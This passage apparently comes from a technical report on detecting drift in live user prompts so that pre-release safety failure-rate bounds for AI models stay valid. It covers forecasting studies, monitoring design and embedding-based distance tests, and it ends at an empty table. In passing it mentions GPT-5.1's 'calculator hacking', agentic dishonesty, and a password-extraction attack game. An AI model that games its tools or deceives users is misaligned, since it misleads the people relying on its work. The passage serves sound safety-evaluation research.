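The system-prompt updates mentioned earlier, and other adjustments OpenAI made during those weeks, could explain this variation just as well as drift. The weekly counts are also small. The roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 cover about seven weeks, or 27,000 a week. A misbehavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear two or three times in a typical week, and could easily appear once in one week and five times in another without any change in traffic or the model.

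Williams and colleagues sampled prompts for their forecasts from the whole of the previous deployment, because a long window covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to seasons. The weekly figures led them to think that the most recent traffic might have predicted better. This is plausible, since recent prompts have had less time to drift, but the evidence for it is confounded in the same way as the weekly rates. They did not report a direct comparison between forecasts from the last few weeks and forecasts from the full window.

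### Forecasts from much older prompts

A test with much older prompts gives some idea of what happens over longer periods. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models answer prompts from 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic.

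Using prompts that were two or three years old therefore increased the average error by only about 40%. But this increase doesn't isolate the effect of drift either, because both averages include the simulator's error, and WildChat's volunteers may not have resembled ChatGPT's users even in 2023. WildChat was also much less useful for comparing models. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and the predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

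Some individual forecasts were also far off, which the average does not show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Because the rates span four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but it is far too imprecise for a developer whose promise leaves a margin of only a factor of two.

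The errors were largest for six kinds of misbehavior that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. They report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their mean error of 3.6 times for all eight dishonesty-type categories, six of which are the agentic ones. The finding that agentic errors were larger is therefore more believable than the reported size of the difference.

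WildChat contains few requests for long tasks with tools, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, so its prompts barely test for the failures that occur in current agentic traffic. Old prompts can still reveal some new failures. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat prompts, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its rate in live traffic, even though the model had learned this behavior long after people wrote the prompts.

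### When a larger distance does less harm

None of these comparisons includes a measure of how far the prompts had shifted. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured both the shift and one kind of harm to model performance. They grouped the opening prompts of the 479,000 English conversations in WildChat by date, user type and place. User type depends on how early someone started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. From these groups they built 192 settings in a framework they call LENS. In each setting, a model learns from one group of prompts and then answers prompts from another, for example learning from prompts sent in Tokyo and answering prompts sent in California.

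They fine-tuned three open models on each of 27 sets of prompts, producing 81 models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples, in this case up to 10,000 prompts with answers from OpenAI's models.

Their main measure of drift was MAUVE, a score that researchers first developed to compare machine-written text with human text. It sorts the embeddings of two samples into clusters and compares how the samples are spread over the clusters. A score near 1 means the samples are alike, and one near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from WildChat scored 0.96 against each other on average.

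To measure harm, Seegmiller and Preum trained an "oracle" for each setting from the same base model, using the group of prompts on which both models would be tested. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons the oracle won.

| Prompts differ by | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
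| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Measured by MAUVE, prompts differed more over time than between user groups, but the loss rate over time was only half the rate between user groups. Prompts differed much more between places than between user groups, but the loss rates were almost the same. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places, with a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average over time. The model trained on Tokyo prompts still had a loss rate of 77%.

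The study's design is part of the explanation. The oracle for a given month is trained on all months up to and including that one. Counting from month 0, the oracle for month 7 gets only about an eighth of its training data from month 7, and half from the same months as a competitor trained on months 0 to 3, so the two models are bound to be similar. The oracle for a user group, however, is trained only on that group, and its competitor only on another. The loss rates over time and between user groups are therefore not directly comparable, and the table is weak evidence that drift over time does less harm.

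In the comparisons over time, MAUVE tended to fall and the loss rate tended to rise as the gap between training and testing grew. MAUVE may therefore be a fair guide to harm for one kind of drift in one service, but the same score does not necessarily indicate the same harm for other kinds.

### What a loss to an oracle means for safety

A loss rate against an oracle differs from a failure rate because a model can lose every comparison without giving an unacceptable answer. Seegmiller and Preum told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Suppose someone asks about the maximum dose of ibuprofen, and both models give the right dose, but the oracle explains it better. The other model loses the comparison, although its answer is acceptable. If both models give the same dangerous dose, the judge may well call a tie even though both have failed.

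In the comparisons over time, the models trained on older prompts lost 44% and won 37%. Two identical models would win and lose equally often, so the net disadvantage was about 7 percentage points, smaller than the loss rate alone suggests.

The study shows that fine-tuning on the right users' prompts can make small models more helpful to those users, which matters to a company that trains a narrow model on last year's requests. But a pre-release bound concerns the difference between test prompts and live prompts, and a model can do well or badly on new prompts whether or not it trained on similar ones. Seegmiller and Preum also used the version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so their data had few of the prompts most likely to cause safety failures.

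### A new template or a harder mix

Changing the format of prompts can break an error-rate guarantee even when their topics stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that answer multiple-choice science questions only when their confidence is above a cutoff. The researchers used graded examples and the Clopper–Pearson bound to choose the cutoff so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong.

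With the original prompt template, 7.3% of the answers from the model Qwen3-4B were wrong. A template in formal academic language raised this only to 7.8%. But with a step-by-step reasoning template and the same cutoff, 20.3% of the answers were wrong, twice the permitted rate. Choosing a new cutoff from examples in the new template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 67% under the old cutoff.

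A monitor that tracks topic shares would have missed this change, because every prompt was still a science question. Something similar could happen to a deployed assistant if a company rewrites the prompt template in its app. All of the company's traffic would change at once, with no new topics or users.

Salem and colleagues also changed the mix of questions while keeping the template the same. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, chose the cutoff using equal shares of each, and then raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The average error rate for Qwen3-4B rose from 7.0% to 9.9%. Across repeated random splits of the data, the share of trials with an error rate above the 10% limit rose from 11% to 47%.

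Hard questions had a share ratio of 1.5, and the error rate rose by a factor of 1.4. This was close to the worst increase one would expect, because the hard questions contained most of the errors. Salem and colleagues had defined "hard" by the model's own lack of confidence, which made that likely. But when they sorted the questions by a different model's confidence, 31% to 39% of trials still exceeded the limit, depending on the model. Drift toward harder questions could also happen naturally, for example if people come to trust an assistant with more difficult work.

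### A new family of attacks

Wording has an even larger effect on rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used Grok-3 to write 25 rewordings of each request in a harmful set. The probability of a harmful reply could change by several orders of magnitude between versions with the same meaning. A developer who tests one version of a request therefore learns little about the others.

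Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied what happens to a forecast when the tests lack the most dangerous kinds of prompts. They used a method by Jones and colleagues that scores how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, fits a straight line to the highest scores, and extends the line to predict the highest score in a much larger deployment. In their toy game, a small model must keep a password secret, and each prompt tries to extract it. A prompt's score depends on the probability that the model's reply begins with the password.

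When the test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, the forecast of the highest probability was typically off by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 60. The game was deliberately made hard to forecast by including a few very effective attacks that a small test set would usually miss. When the tests contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained only the other families, the typical error grew to 3.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

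Such an extreme split is unlikely in ordinary traffic, but it resembles what happens when attackers discover a technique that the developer never tested. Fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast greatly reduced the error, but this required samples of the new attacks, which a developer would not have if the attacks were unforeseen.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that a small distance between two sets of prompts does not guarantee similar worst cases. However small the distance is by two standard measures, the highest scores can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough.

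### The missing measurement

None of these studies connects a measure of drift that a developer could monitor to a change in the rate of safety failures. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates on old and new prompts but didn't report the distance between the two sets of prompts. Seegmiller and Preum reported the distance but measured helpfulness. Salem and colleagues changed the mix by a known amount, but the failures they counted were wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Nobody reported the safety failure rate for each topic in live traffic, so we cannot check how close real drift comes to the share-ratio limit.

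OpenAI also does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A bound of 1 in 10,000 is well above that rate, but a bound on catastrophic failures would probably have to be much lower.

A developer with access to live traffic could fill most of the gap. Each month, it would run the same model with the same system prompt on a new sample of prompts, grade the replies in the same way, and record the share of prompts on each topic. OpenAI has most of the necessary tools, and its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 include estimates of disallowed content on recent user traffic. The main expense would be grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 failures in 10,000, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer would need about 180,000 graded replies from each of the two months being compared.

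## Choosing the reference sample and recording live traffic

A developer can compare live traffic with the test prompts or with a sample of traffic from just after launch. Only the comparison with the test prompts can show whether the pre-release bound applies to current traffic, because the developer computed the bound from those prompts. The comparison with the post-launch sample shows whether traffic has changed since launch.

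The two comparisons can disagree in either direction. Suppose medication questions made up 0.5% of the invented assistant's tests and 1.5% of its traffic at launch, and now make up 2% of its traffic. They have grown by a third since launch, but their share ratio against the tests is 4, and it already exceeded the limit of 2 at launch. Suppose instead that they had grown from 0.1% of traffic at launch to 0.4%. They would have quadrupled but would still be below their tested share of 0.5%, so they could not trigger a re-evaluation.

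A developer needs to compare live prompts with both the test prompts and prompts recorded at launch when the tests never resembled real traffic. Tests written to be tidy or difficult will differ from live prompts every day, and this constant gap can hide a new change. Launch prompts have the same typos and half-finished questions as later ones, so a new change stands out. The developer can then judge whether the change matters from the affected topic's share of live traffic and the number of tests that cover it.

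Traffic in the first few days after a launch may be unusual because people are trying the model out. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's live failure rates on traffic from 7 to 21 days after release, and a similar period would suit a launch sample.

### Fixed and rolling references

The test prompts are a fixed reference, which stays the same until the developer runs new tests. Many drift detectors instead use a rolling reference, such as the previous month's traffic, which moves forward with the live window. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) also describes a growing reference, which keeps its starting point and adds new data as it arrives.

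Suppose medication questions grow from 0.5% to 2% of traffic over six months, rising by the same percentage each month, and then stay at 2%. The table shows the share ratio each reference would give. The rolling reference is traffic from one month earlier, and the growing reference is all traffic since launch.

| Months since launch | Medication share | Fixed | Growing | Rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
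| 3 | 1% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The ratio reaches the limit of 2 after three months with the fixed reference, but never with either of the others. In monthly samples of 10,000 prompts, the number of medication questions would rise from about 50 to 63 in the first month, which could easily be chance. Larger samples would make the rise clear, but the developer would still see only a moderate increase each month, and not that the increases had added up to a factor of four.

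By the eighth month, comparing live traffic with the rolling reference shows no drift, although the failure rate could still be four times the bound. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) describes this weakness. Once the reference and the live window both come from after the change, they no longer differ, so a detector that keeps no earlier evidence can miss the change permanently.

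Rolling references help detect sudden changes, such as a new app that starts sending thousands of prompts a day, and show roughly when those changes began. But a fixed reference is right for the bound, and it should change only when the bound does. A fixed reference can also require less computation. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in online retail data, uses both kinds and reports a substantial reduction with the fixed one.

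The length of the live window also affects which changes are detected. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of detectors that track a classifier's performance, small windows catch sudden drift better but may miss gradual change, while large windows may miss rapid change. Suppose a drug recall pushes medication questions to 8% of traffic for one day. The share ratio is 16 for that day but only 1.5 over a 30-day window. A developer who promised a failure rate for each day needs daily windows, while one who promised a monthly average can use the longer window.

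### Weekly and yearly cycles

A fixed reference raises more alarms than a rolling one when traffic moves in cycles. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. Programming was more common than games on weekdays but less common at weekends. Some school subjects became less common in summer, and conversations about relationships surged around Valentine's Day.

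Suppose coding makes up 44% of the invented assistant's prompts on weekdays and 30% at weekends, which averages to the tested share of 40%. In a weekday sample of 10,000 prompts, coding's share would differ from the tested share by about eight times what chance would typically produce. A statistical test that looks for any difference would raise an alarm every day, even though coding's share ratio never exceeds 1.1. A live window that covers whole weeks removes this cycle.

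Yearly cycles are harder to remove, because comparing each month with the same month a year earlier requires a year of records. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that programming was much less common in September than in January, and suggest that Copilot's users had become less technical. But they had only nine months of data, so the decline could also be partly seasonal. They also report only the rank of each topic, so share ratios cannot be calculated from their results.

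If a flu season raises medication questions to 1.1% of traffic every January, the fixed reference will trigger a re-evaluation every January. This alarm is correct if the developer promised a failure rate for each month, and unnecessary if the promise covers only the yearly average. The developer could raise the alarm level in winter, but running more tests may be simpler. The formula with test counts would allow a share of 1.1% with 165 clean medication tests, 15 more than the developer already has.

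### Prompts, conversations or users

A topic's share depends on whether the developer counts conversations or prompts, because some topics have longer conversations than others. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat, found that translation conversations averaged 1.35 turns and greetings 1.05, while conversations about learning or advice tended to be longer. If medication conversations have four prompts each and all others have two, medication can be 1% of conversations but about 2% of prompts. If medication was 0.5% of the tested prompts, comparing that with its 1% share of conversations would give a share ratio of 2 instead of 4.

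The failure rate is a share of prompts, so the developer should count prompts in both the reference sample and the live window. Williams and colleagues did this by sampling user messages uniformly. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead took one random prompt from each conversation with M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's assistant for businesses. This gives a two-message conversation the same weight as a fifty-message one. They also gave their classifier three other prompts from the conversation as context, since a request such as "give me 10 more" has no clear topic alone.

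Counting conversations or users makes sense if the promise is about them, for example that at most 1 in 1,000 users will see a failure in a month. The developer would then have to test and monitor in the same unit.

Even when the developer counts prompts, it matters which users sent them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, an earlier Microsoft assistant, over six months of 2024. They also sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the wider user population. In the daily samples, text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks, a share ratio of 1.9, while simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Individual users changed much less, and most of the drift came from new users whose habits differed from those of earlier ones.

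Hicke and Tomlinson left out everyone who had used the service in the previous three months. Since established users kept their habits, traffic as a whole probably drifted less than these figures suggest. The developer can still use the finding to look for early signs of drift, by comparing new users' prompts with everyone else's.

### How repeated prompts shrink the sample

Statisticians use the *design effect* to measure how much information a sample loses when many of its prompts come from the same people. When each user contributes m prompts,

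design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × within-user correlation

The correlation is 0 if prompts from the same user are no more alike than prompts from different users, and 1 if each user's prompts are always on the same topic. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a live window holds 10,000 prompts, ten from each of 1,000 users, and the within-user correlation for medication is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the window gives about as much information as 2,700 independent prompts. If medication's true share is 0.5%, the developer expects 50 medication questions. A count of 70 would be nearly three standard deviations above that if the prompts were independent, but with this correlation it is about one and a half standard deviations above. A few users who each asked several medication questions could easily account for the excess.

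Heavy users reduce the effective sample size more than the average number of prompts per user suggests. When users send different numbers of prompts, the m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared prompt counts per user divided by the total number of prompts. If one user sends 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts and 9,000 others send one each, the design effect is about 31, and the window is equivalent to little more than 300 independent prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar problem in the newest version of WildChat, which had huge spikes of prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. They avoided most of these spikes by dropping all data from September 2024 onwards.

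The developer should keep such prompts when calculating shares, because the model can fail on them too and they count towards the failure rate. To calculate uncertainty, the developer can treat each user, rather than each prompt, as one unit. One way to do this is a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the data between the reference sample and the live window to estimate how large a difference chance produces. For repeated measurements of the same person, Song recommends keeping each person's records together in the shuffle when testing for a change from one person to the next.

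Shuffling dependent values individually can cause many false alarms. Song simulated 1,000 sequences in which each value was correlated with the previous one but there was no real change to detect. A test that should have raised false alarms in 5% of them did so in 48.8%. Shuffling blocks of five values lowered this rate to 10%, and the test found 70% of real changes. Blocks of 20 lowered it to 4.5%, but the test then found only 22% of real changes. The dependence in this simulation was over time, not within users, but both kinds make a sample seem more informative than it is.

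The reference sample can have the same problem. If the 30,000 tests had come from 3,000 users with ten prompts each, and failures had a within-user correlation of 0.05, the sample would be equivalent to about 20,700 independent tests. The bound would rise to roughly 1.4 in 10,000 even without drift.

### Conversations and agents

A monitor should classify each message together with the conversation that led up to it, because the model receives both and the earlier turns can change what the message means. For example, "and for my daughter?" can follow a question about ibuprofen or one about birthday presents.

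When the model works as an agent, its inputs include the outputs of its tools. A pharmacy database might start returning doses in different units, which could raise the failure rate even if users' requests stay the same. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. A developer should therefore record which tools the model called, how often they returned errors and, where privacy rules allow, what they returned.

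Stored tool outputs also make later tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tools in coding tasks, then asked another model to tell the simulated runs from real ones. When the imitating model had no extra information, the simulated run passed as the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the imitating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time and records of past tool calls, among other aids. A judge that guessed at random would be fooled about 50% of the time.

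Agent runs can include hundreds of tool calls, so counting every input separately would let a few long tasks dominate the sample. If a run has 200 calls with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is about 100, and the run provides only about as much information as two independent inputs. If the developer tested the agent on whole tasks, it makes more sense to count live traffic by whole tasks too.

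### Freezing the measuring tools

Topic shares can change because the developer changes how it measures them. Suppose a new topic classifier mislabels 1 in 200 prompts on other topics as medication questions. Medication's apparent share then doubles from 0.5% to about 1%, which is enough to trigger a re-evaluation even though traffic hasn't changed. A new embedding model can have the same effect by moving prompts to different clusters, and so can a new sampling filter, such as one that starts admitting conversations with attached files.

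Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* how badly a classifier can fail when its embeddings change. They trained simple classifiers to recognize toxic comments from the embeddings of small Qwen models, then added noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifiers. Without the noise, a classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. The noise reduced this to about 50%, no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a developer who monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

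This is weaker evidence about small model updates than it may seem. Sahoo and colleagues describe the damaging change as a turn of about one degree, but by their formula for random noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions would turn an embedding by about 30 degrees. They also warn that real updates may change embeddings differently. Still, their advice to retrain such classifiers with every model update is sound, because two models can place the same text in completely different positions.

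The safest embedding model for drift monitoring is one that is separate from the deployed assistant and does not change when the assistant does. The developer should freeze it along with the topic clusters, classifier and sampling filter, and store their version numbers with every batch of results. Freezing is difficult when the classifier is a language model hosted by another company, because that company may withdraw it. The developer can avoid this problem by storing a copy of an open model.

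If the developer has to update the tools, they can run the old and new versions on the same live prompts for a few weeks, so that any difference in the results comes from the update. They must also reprocess the reference sample with the new version, which is possible only if the sample's text still exists.

### Excluded traffic

Most developers cannot monitor all their traffic. Besides business accounts and the other exclusions already mentioned, Williams and colleagues left out OpenAI's employees, its coding agent Codex and Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users do not want to keep. Such exclusions can change the mix of uses considerably. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, and cite 27% for ChatGPT.

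Suppose the invented assistant's developer can see 80% of prompts, and 0.6% of these concern medication, which gives a share ratio of 1.2. The other 20% come from business customers, including a hospital group, and 3% of those prompts concern medication. The true share is then 0.8 × 0.6% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.08%, so the true ratio is about 2.2 and the promise may already be broken.

Applying the same filter to the tests and live traffic makes the comparison fair, but the bound then covers only traffic that passes the filter. The developer can either limit the promise to that traffic or ask business customers for topic counts, which reveal much less than the prompts would.

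The excluded part can also change size. If half the people who ask about medication switched to temporary chats, the topic's visible share would fall by about half while its true share stayed the same. The developer can count excluded prompts without reading them, and a sudden change in their number is a reason to distrust the visible shares.

### Limits on what the developer may store

Privacy rules also restrict the traffic a developer can analyze. In both Microsoft studies, software classified the conversations and no researcher read them. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) explains that the system for its consumer Copilot extracts only a summary of each conversation, which is then used to identify the topic and intent. Counts and colleagues released only totals based on at least five users from five customer organizations, and Hicke and Tomlinson released only totals covering more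 than 200 users.

These minimums can hide the small topics that matter most for the bound. An untested topic can use up the invented assistant's margin at 0.01% of traffic. If the developer could see only topics with more than 200 users, and each user asked one question, a topic that size would stay hidden until the window held more than 2 million prompts, or about two days of traffic. With a minimum of five users, it would become visible after about 50,000 prompts.

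A developer who deletes the text of prompts can still track each topic's share of traffic by storing topic labels, along with a few other attributes such as the prompt's language. But the developer cannot split those labels into finer topics later. If the stored label is only "medication", nobody can find out how many of the questions concerned children. It is therefore worth choosing the finer topics before collection starts, at least for subjects where a mistake would be dangerous.

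People outside the company have even less data. OpenAI notes that labs usually cannot share real conversations with independent researchers. A developer could still publish the topic shares of the reference sample, the number of tests in each topic and a list of excluded traffic. Outsiders could then recalculate the share-ratio limit whenever the developer released new topic shares for live traffic.

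## Comparing prompts by their embeddings

Once a developer has fixed the reference sample, the live window and the embedding model, they compare two large sets of points, one point per prompt, and decide whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain. Several statistical distances can be used for this. None of them needs a list of topics, so they can detect changes that nobody thought to count. But they add up differences over all traffic, so a topic that makes up 2% of prompts contributes very little to the total.

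### The distance between averages

The simplest method averages the embeddings in each set and measures the distance between the two averages. It is fast, and the developer can keep the average after deleting the prompts.

Very different sets of prompts can have the same average embedding, though. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, and prompts about cooking lie at (1, 0), law at (−1, 0), music at (0, 1) and sport at (0, −1). A reference sample split evenly between cooking and law has an average of (0, 0), and so does live traffic split evenly between music and sport. The distance between the averages is zero, even though the two sets share no topics. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an exact match is unlikely, but changes can still partly cancel in the average.

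A recent safety filter for language models, *HoloAegis* (2026), applies this method within single conversations. It keeps a fast and a slow running average of the conversation's embeddings and rescales both to length 1 at every turn. It raises an alert when their cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions agree, falls below a threshold. A developer could do the same for all traffic, but the slow average is a rolling reference, so it would gradually absorb the drift. Rescaling also discards the length of the average, which tends to shrink as prompts become more varied.

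### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses similarities between pairs of prompts. The developer chooses a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that is large when the embeddings x and y lie close together, and computes

MMD² = (average k over reference pairs) + (average k over live pairs) − 2 × (average k over mixed pairs)

where a mixed pair has one prompt from each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, mixed pairs are about as similar as the others, and the result is close to zero.

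A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is the distance between x and y, and σ is a setting called the bandwidth. With σ = 1, two prompts at the same point have a similarity of 1, a cooking and a law prompt 0.14, and a cooking and a music prompt 0.37. In the example above, random pairs from the same set therefore have an average similarity of 0.57, and mixed pairs 0.37. This gives MMD² = 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, so MMD detects the change that the averages miss.

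MMD is also a distance between averages, but it averages a list of features defined by the kernel k. If k is the dot product of the two embeddings, the features are just the entries of the embedding, and MMD is the distance between average embeddings. The Gaussian kernel defines infinitely many features, and two distributions have the same average for every feature only if they are identical.

With a finite sample, the choice of kernel matters a lot. Many developers set σ to the median distance between all pairs of points, a rule that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) calls the median heuristic. In the invented assistant's traffic, about two thirds of pairs join prompts on different topics, so the median mostly reflects distances between the large topics. Song adds that when embeddings have many dimensions, distances between pairs can become nearly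 equal, so the kernel's values vary little from pair to pair.

In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) point out that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels would need huge samples to detect a change in what complex photographs show. They instead train a kernel on one part of the data and run the test on the rest. They tried this on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the newer CIFAR-10.1. With 1,000 training images from each, the test detected the difference 67% of the time. With eight times as many from CIFAR-10, it detected the difference 99.9% of the time, while a version that used equal numbers from both collections in each comparison did so 82% of the time. A developer with more reference prompts than live ones should therefore use them all.

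The main practical cost is the number of pairs. Two samples of 30,000 prompts contain 1.8 billion of them.

### Classifiers and nearest neighbors

A developer can also train a classifier to tell reference prompts from live ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one set 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sets are the same size and come from the same distribution, the accuracy will be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n for n test prompts. With 10,000 test prompts this is half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% would be strong evidence of drift.

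According to Song, the best possible classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% by half the total variation distance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 52%, the total variation distance is therefore at least 4%. When one set is larger, always guessing that set already gives more than 50% accuracy, so the developer has to compare the classifier's accuracy with this higher figure.

A classifier can miss drift because it has too little data to learn the pattern. Using more prompts for training helps but leaves fewer for testing. A classifier that only memorizes its training prompts will do no better than chance on the test prompts.

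Nearest-neighbor tests need no training. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, pool the reference and live samples, find each reference point's nearest neighbor, and count how many of these neighbors are reference points. With 1,000 points in each sample and no drift, the count would be about 500. If live prompts have moved away from the reference prompts, fewer reference prompts have a live nearest neighbor, and the count rises. In the example with four topics, it would reach 1,000. These tests respond strongly when prompts appear in new places but weakly when a familiar kind of prompt becomes somewhat more common. Song warns that hubs, points that are the nearest neighbor of many others, can also obscure a change.

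### How MAUVE is computed

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, describe how to compute the score that Seegmiller and Preum used on WildChat:

1. Embed both samples and cluster them together.
2. Record the share of each sample that falls in each cluster. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
3. Mix them as R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to R, which is Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Rᵢ), and the same for Q. Mixing keeps both finite even if one sample has no prompts in some cluster.
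5. Convert each divergence D to exp(−cD), where c is a scaling constant, and plot the two results against each other for every λ. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve.

*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that changing c changes the score but not how it ranks several models. The score also depends on the number of texts and clusters. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026) found that with the standard choice of one cluster per ten texts, the score was still not stable at 5,000 texts. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025), which used 1,000 texts, 100 clusters and c = 5, cautions that absolute values can vary with implementation details.

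MAUVE is therefore useful for comparing months under identical settings, but a fixed cutoff such as 0.9 has no general meaning. MAUVE is also awkward for monitoring because its clusters change with every new live window.

### Calibration by shuffling

Each of these distances can be interpreted only by comparing it with the noise expected without drift. For squared MMD, the variance formula by Wei and colleagues implies that this noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 × s/n for two samples of n prompts each, where s measures how widely the embeddings spread under the kernel. If s is 0.35, which is a rough guess, the standard deviation is about 1/n. A squared MMD of 0.0001 would then be a tenth of the standard deviation with 1,000 prompts per sample, but ten times the standard deviation with 100,000.

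A permutation test measures the noise from the prompts themselves:

1. Compute the distance between the reference sample and the live window.
2. Pool all the prompts and shuffle them.
3. Split them into two groups of the original sizes, ignoring where each prompt came from.
4. Compute the distance between the two groups.
5. Repeat the last three steps many times, for example 999.

If traffic has not changed, the original split is just one more random split, and its distance should not stand out. Song gives the formula for the p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large without drift:

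p = (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 12 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the observed distance, p = 13/1,000 = 0.013. A developer who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would raise an alarm at this value. With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, so a threshold below 0.01 requires more shuffles.

For MMD, the developer can compute all the similarities once and shuffle only the labels. The developer has to repeat any step that uses the labels, such as training a classifier, for every shuffle, unless the test uses prompts that weren't used in that step. Each shuffle should keep prompts from the same user together, for the reasons given earlier.

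The alternative is to estimate the noise with a formula, but the formula's assumptions can fail on text. When Zakharov and colleagues applied their formula to text embeddings, the false-alarm rate could deviate from the intended 5%. Shuffling the labels brought it close to 5%.

A small p-value shows only that the two distributions probably differ, and the cause may be harmless, such as the weekday cycle in coding questions. Testing every day adds more false alarms, so the significance level has to account for the repeated tests.

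### Why a small topic barely registers

Suppose one topic's share rises from p to q while the others shrink proportionally. Write T for the topic's average list of kernel features and R for the average over everything else. The reference average is pT + (1 − p)R and the live average is qT + (1 − q)R. Subtracting one from the other gives

MMD = (q − p) × (distance between T and R)

For the invented assistant, the share of medication questions rises by 1.5 percentage points. If their distance from the other prompts is 0.5, MMD is 0.015 × 0.5 = 0.0075, and squared MMD is about 0.00006. With noise of 1/n, squared MMD only equals the noise when each sample has very roughly 18,000 prompts. An 80% chance of detecting this drift, which may already have quadrupled the failure rate, would take about 45,000 prompts per sample.

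The developer also needs to act before medication reaches 2% of traffic. At 1%, the share that triggers a re-evaluation, the gain is only half a percentage point and squared MMD is about 0.000006. Reducing the noise to that level would take about 160,000 prompts in each sample. The reference sample has only 30,000, so enlarging the live window can at most halve the noise, to about 0.000017, which is still too high.

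MMD can also be the same for changes that carry very different risks. If coding questions are as far from the rest as medication questions are, a rise in their share from 40% to 41.5% produces the same MMD as the growth in medication questions, but a share ratio of only 1.04. On weekdays, when coding reaches 44%, squared MMD is about 0.0004, seven times the value for the medication drift. An alarm threshold high enough to avoid triggering on this weekly cycle would therefore be too high to detect the medication drift, which breaks the bound.

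The other methods have the same problem. The table shows the value each would give with unlimited data, and roughly how many prompts each sample would need for an 80% chance of detecting drift with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that prompts within each topic stay the same and that the classifier uses half its prompts for training.

| Measure | Without drift | Medication at 2% | Prompts per sample |
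|---|---|---|---|
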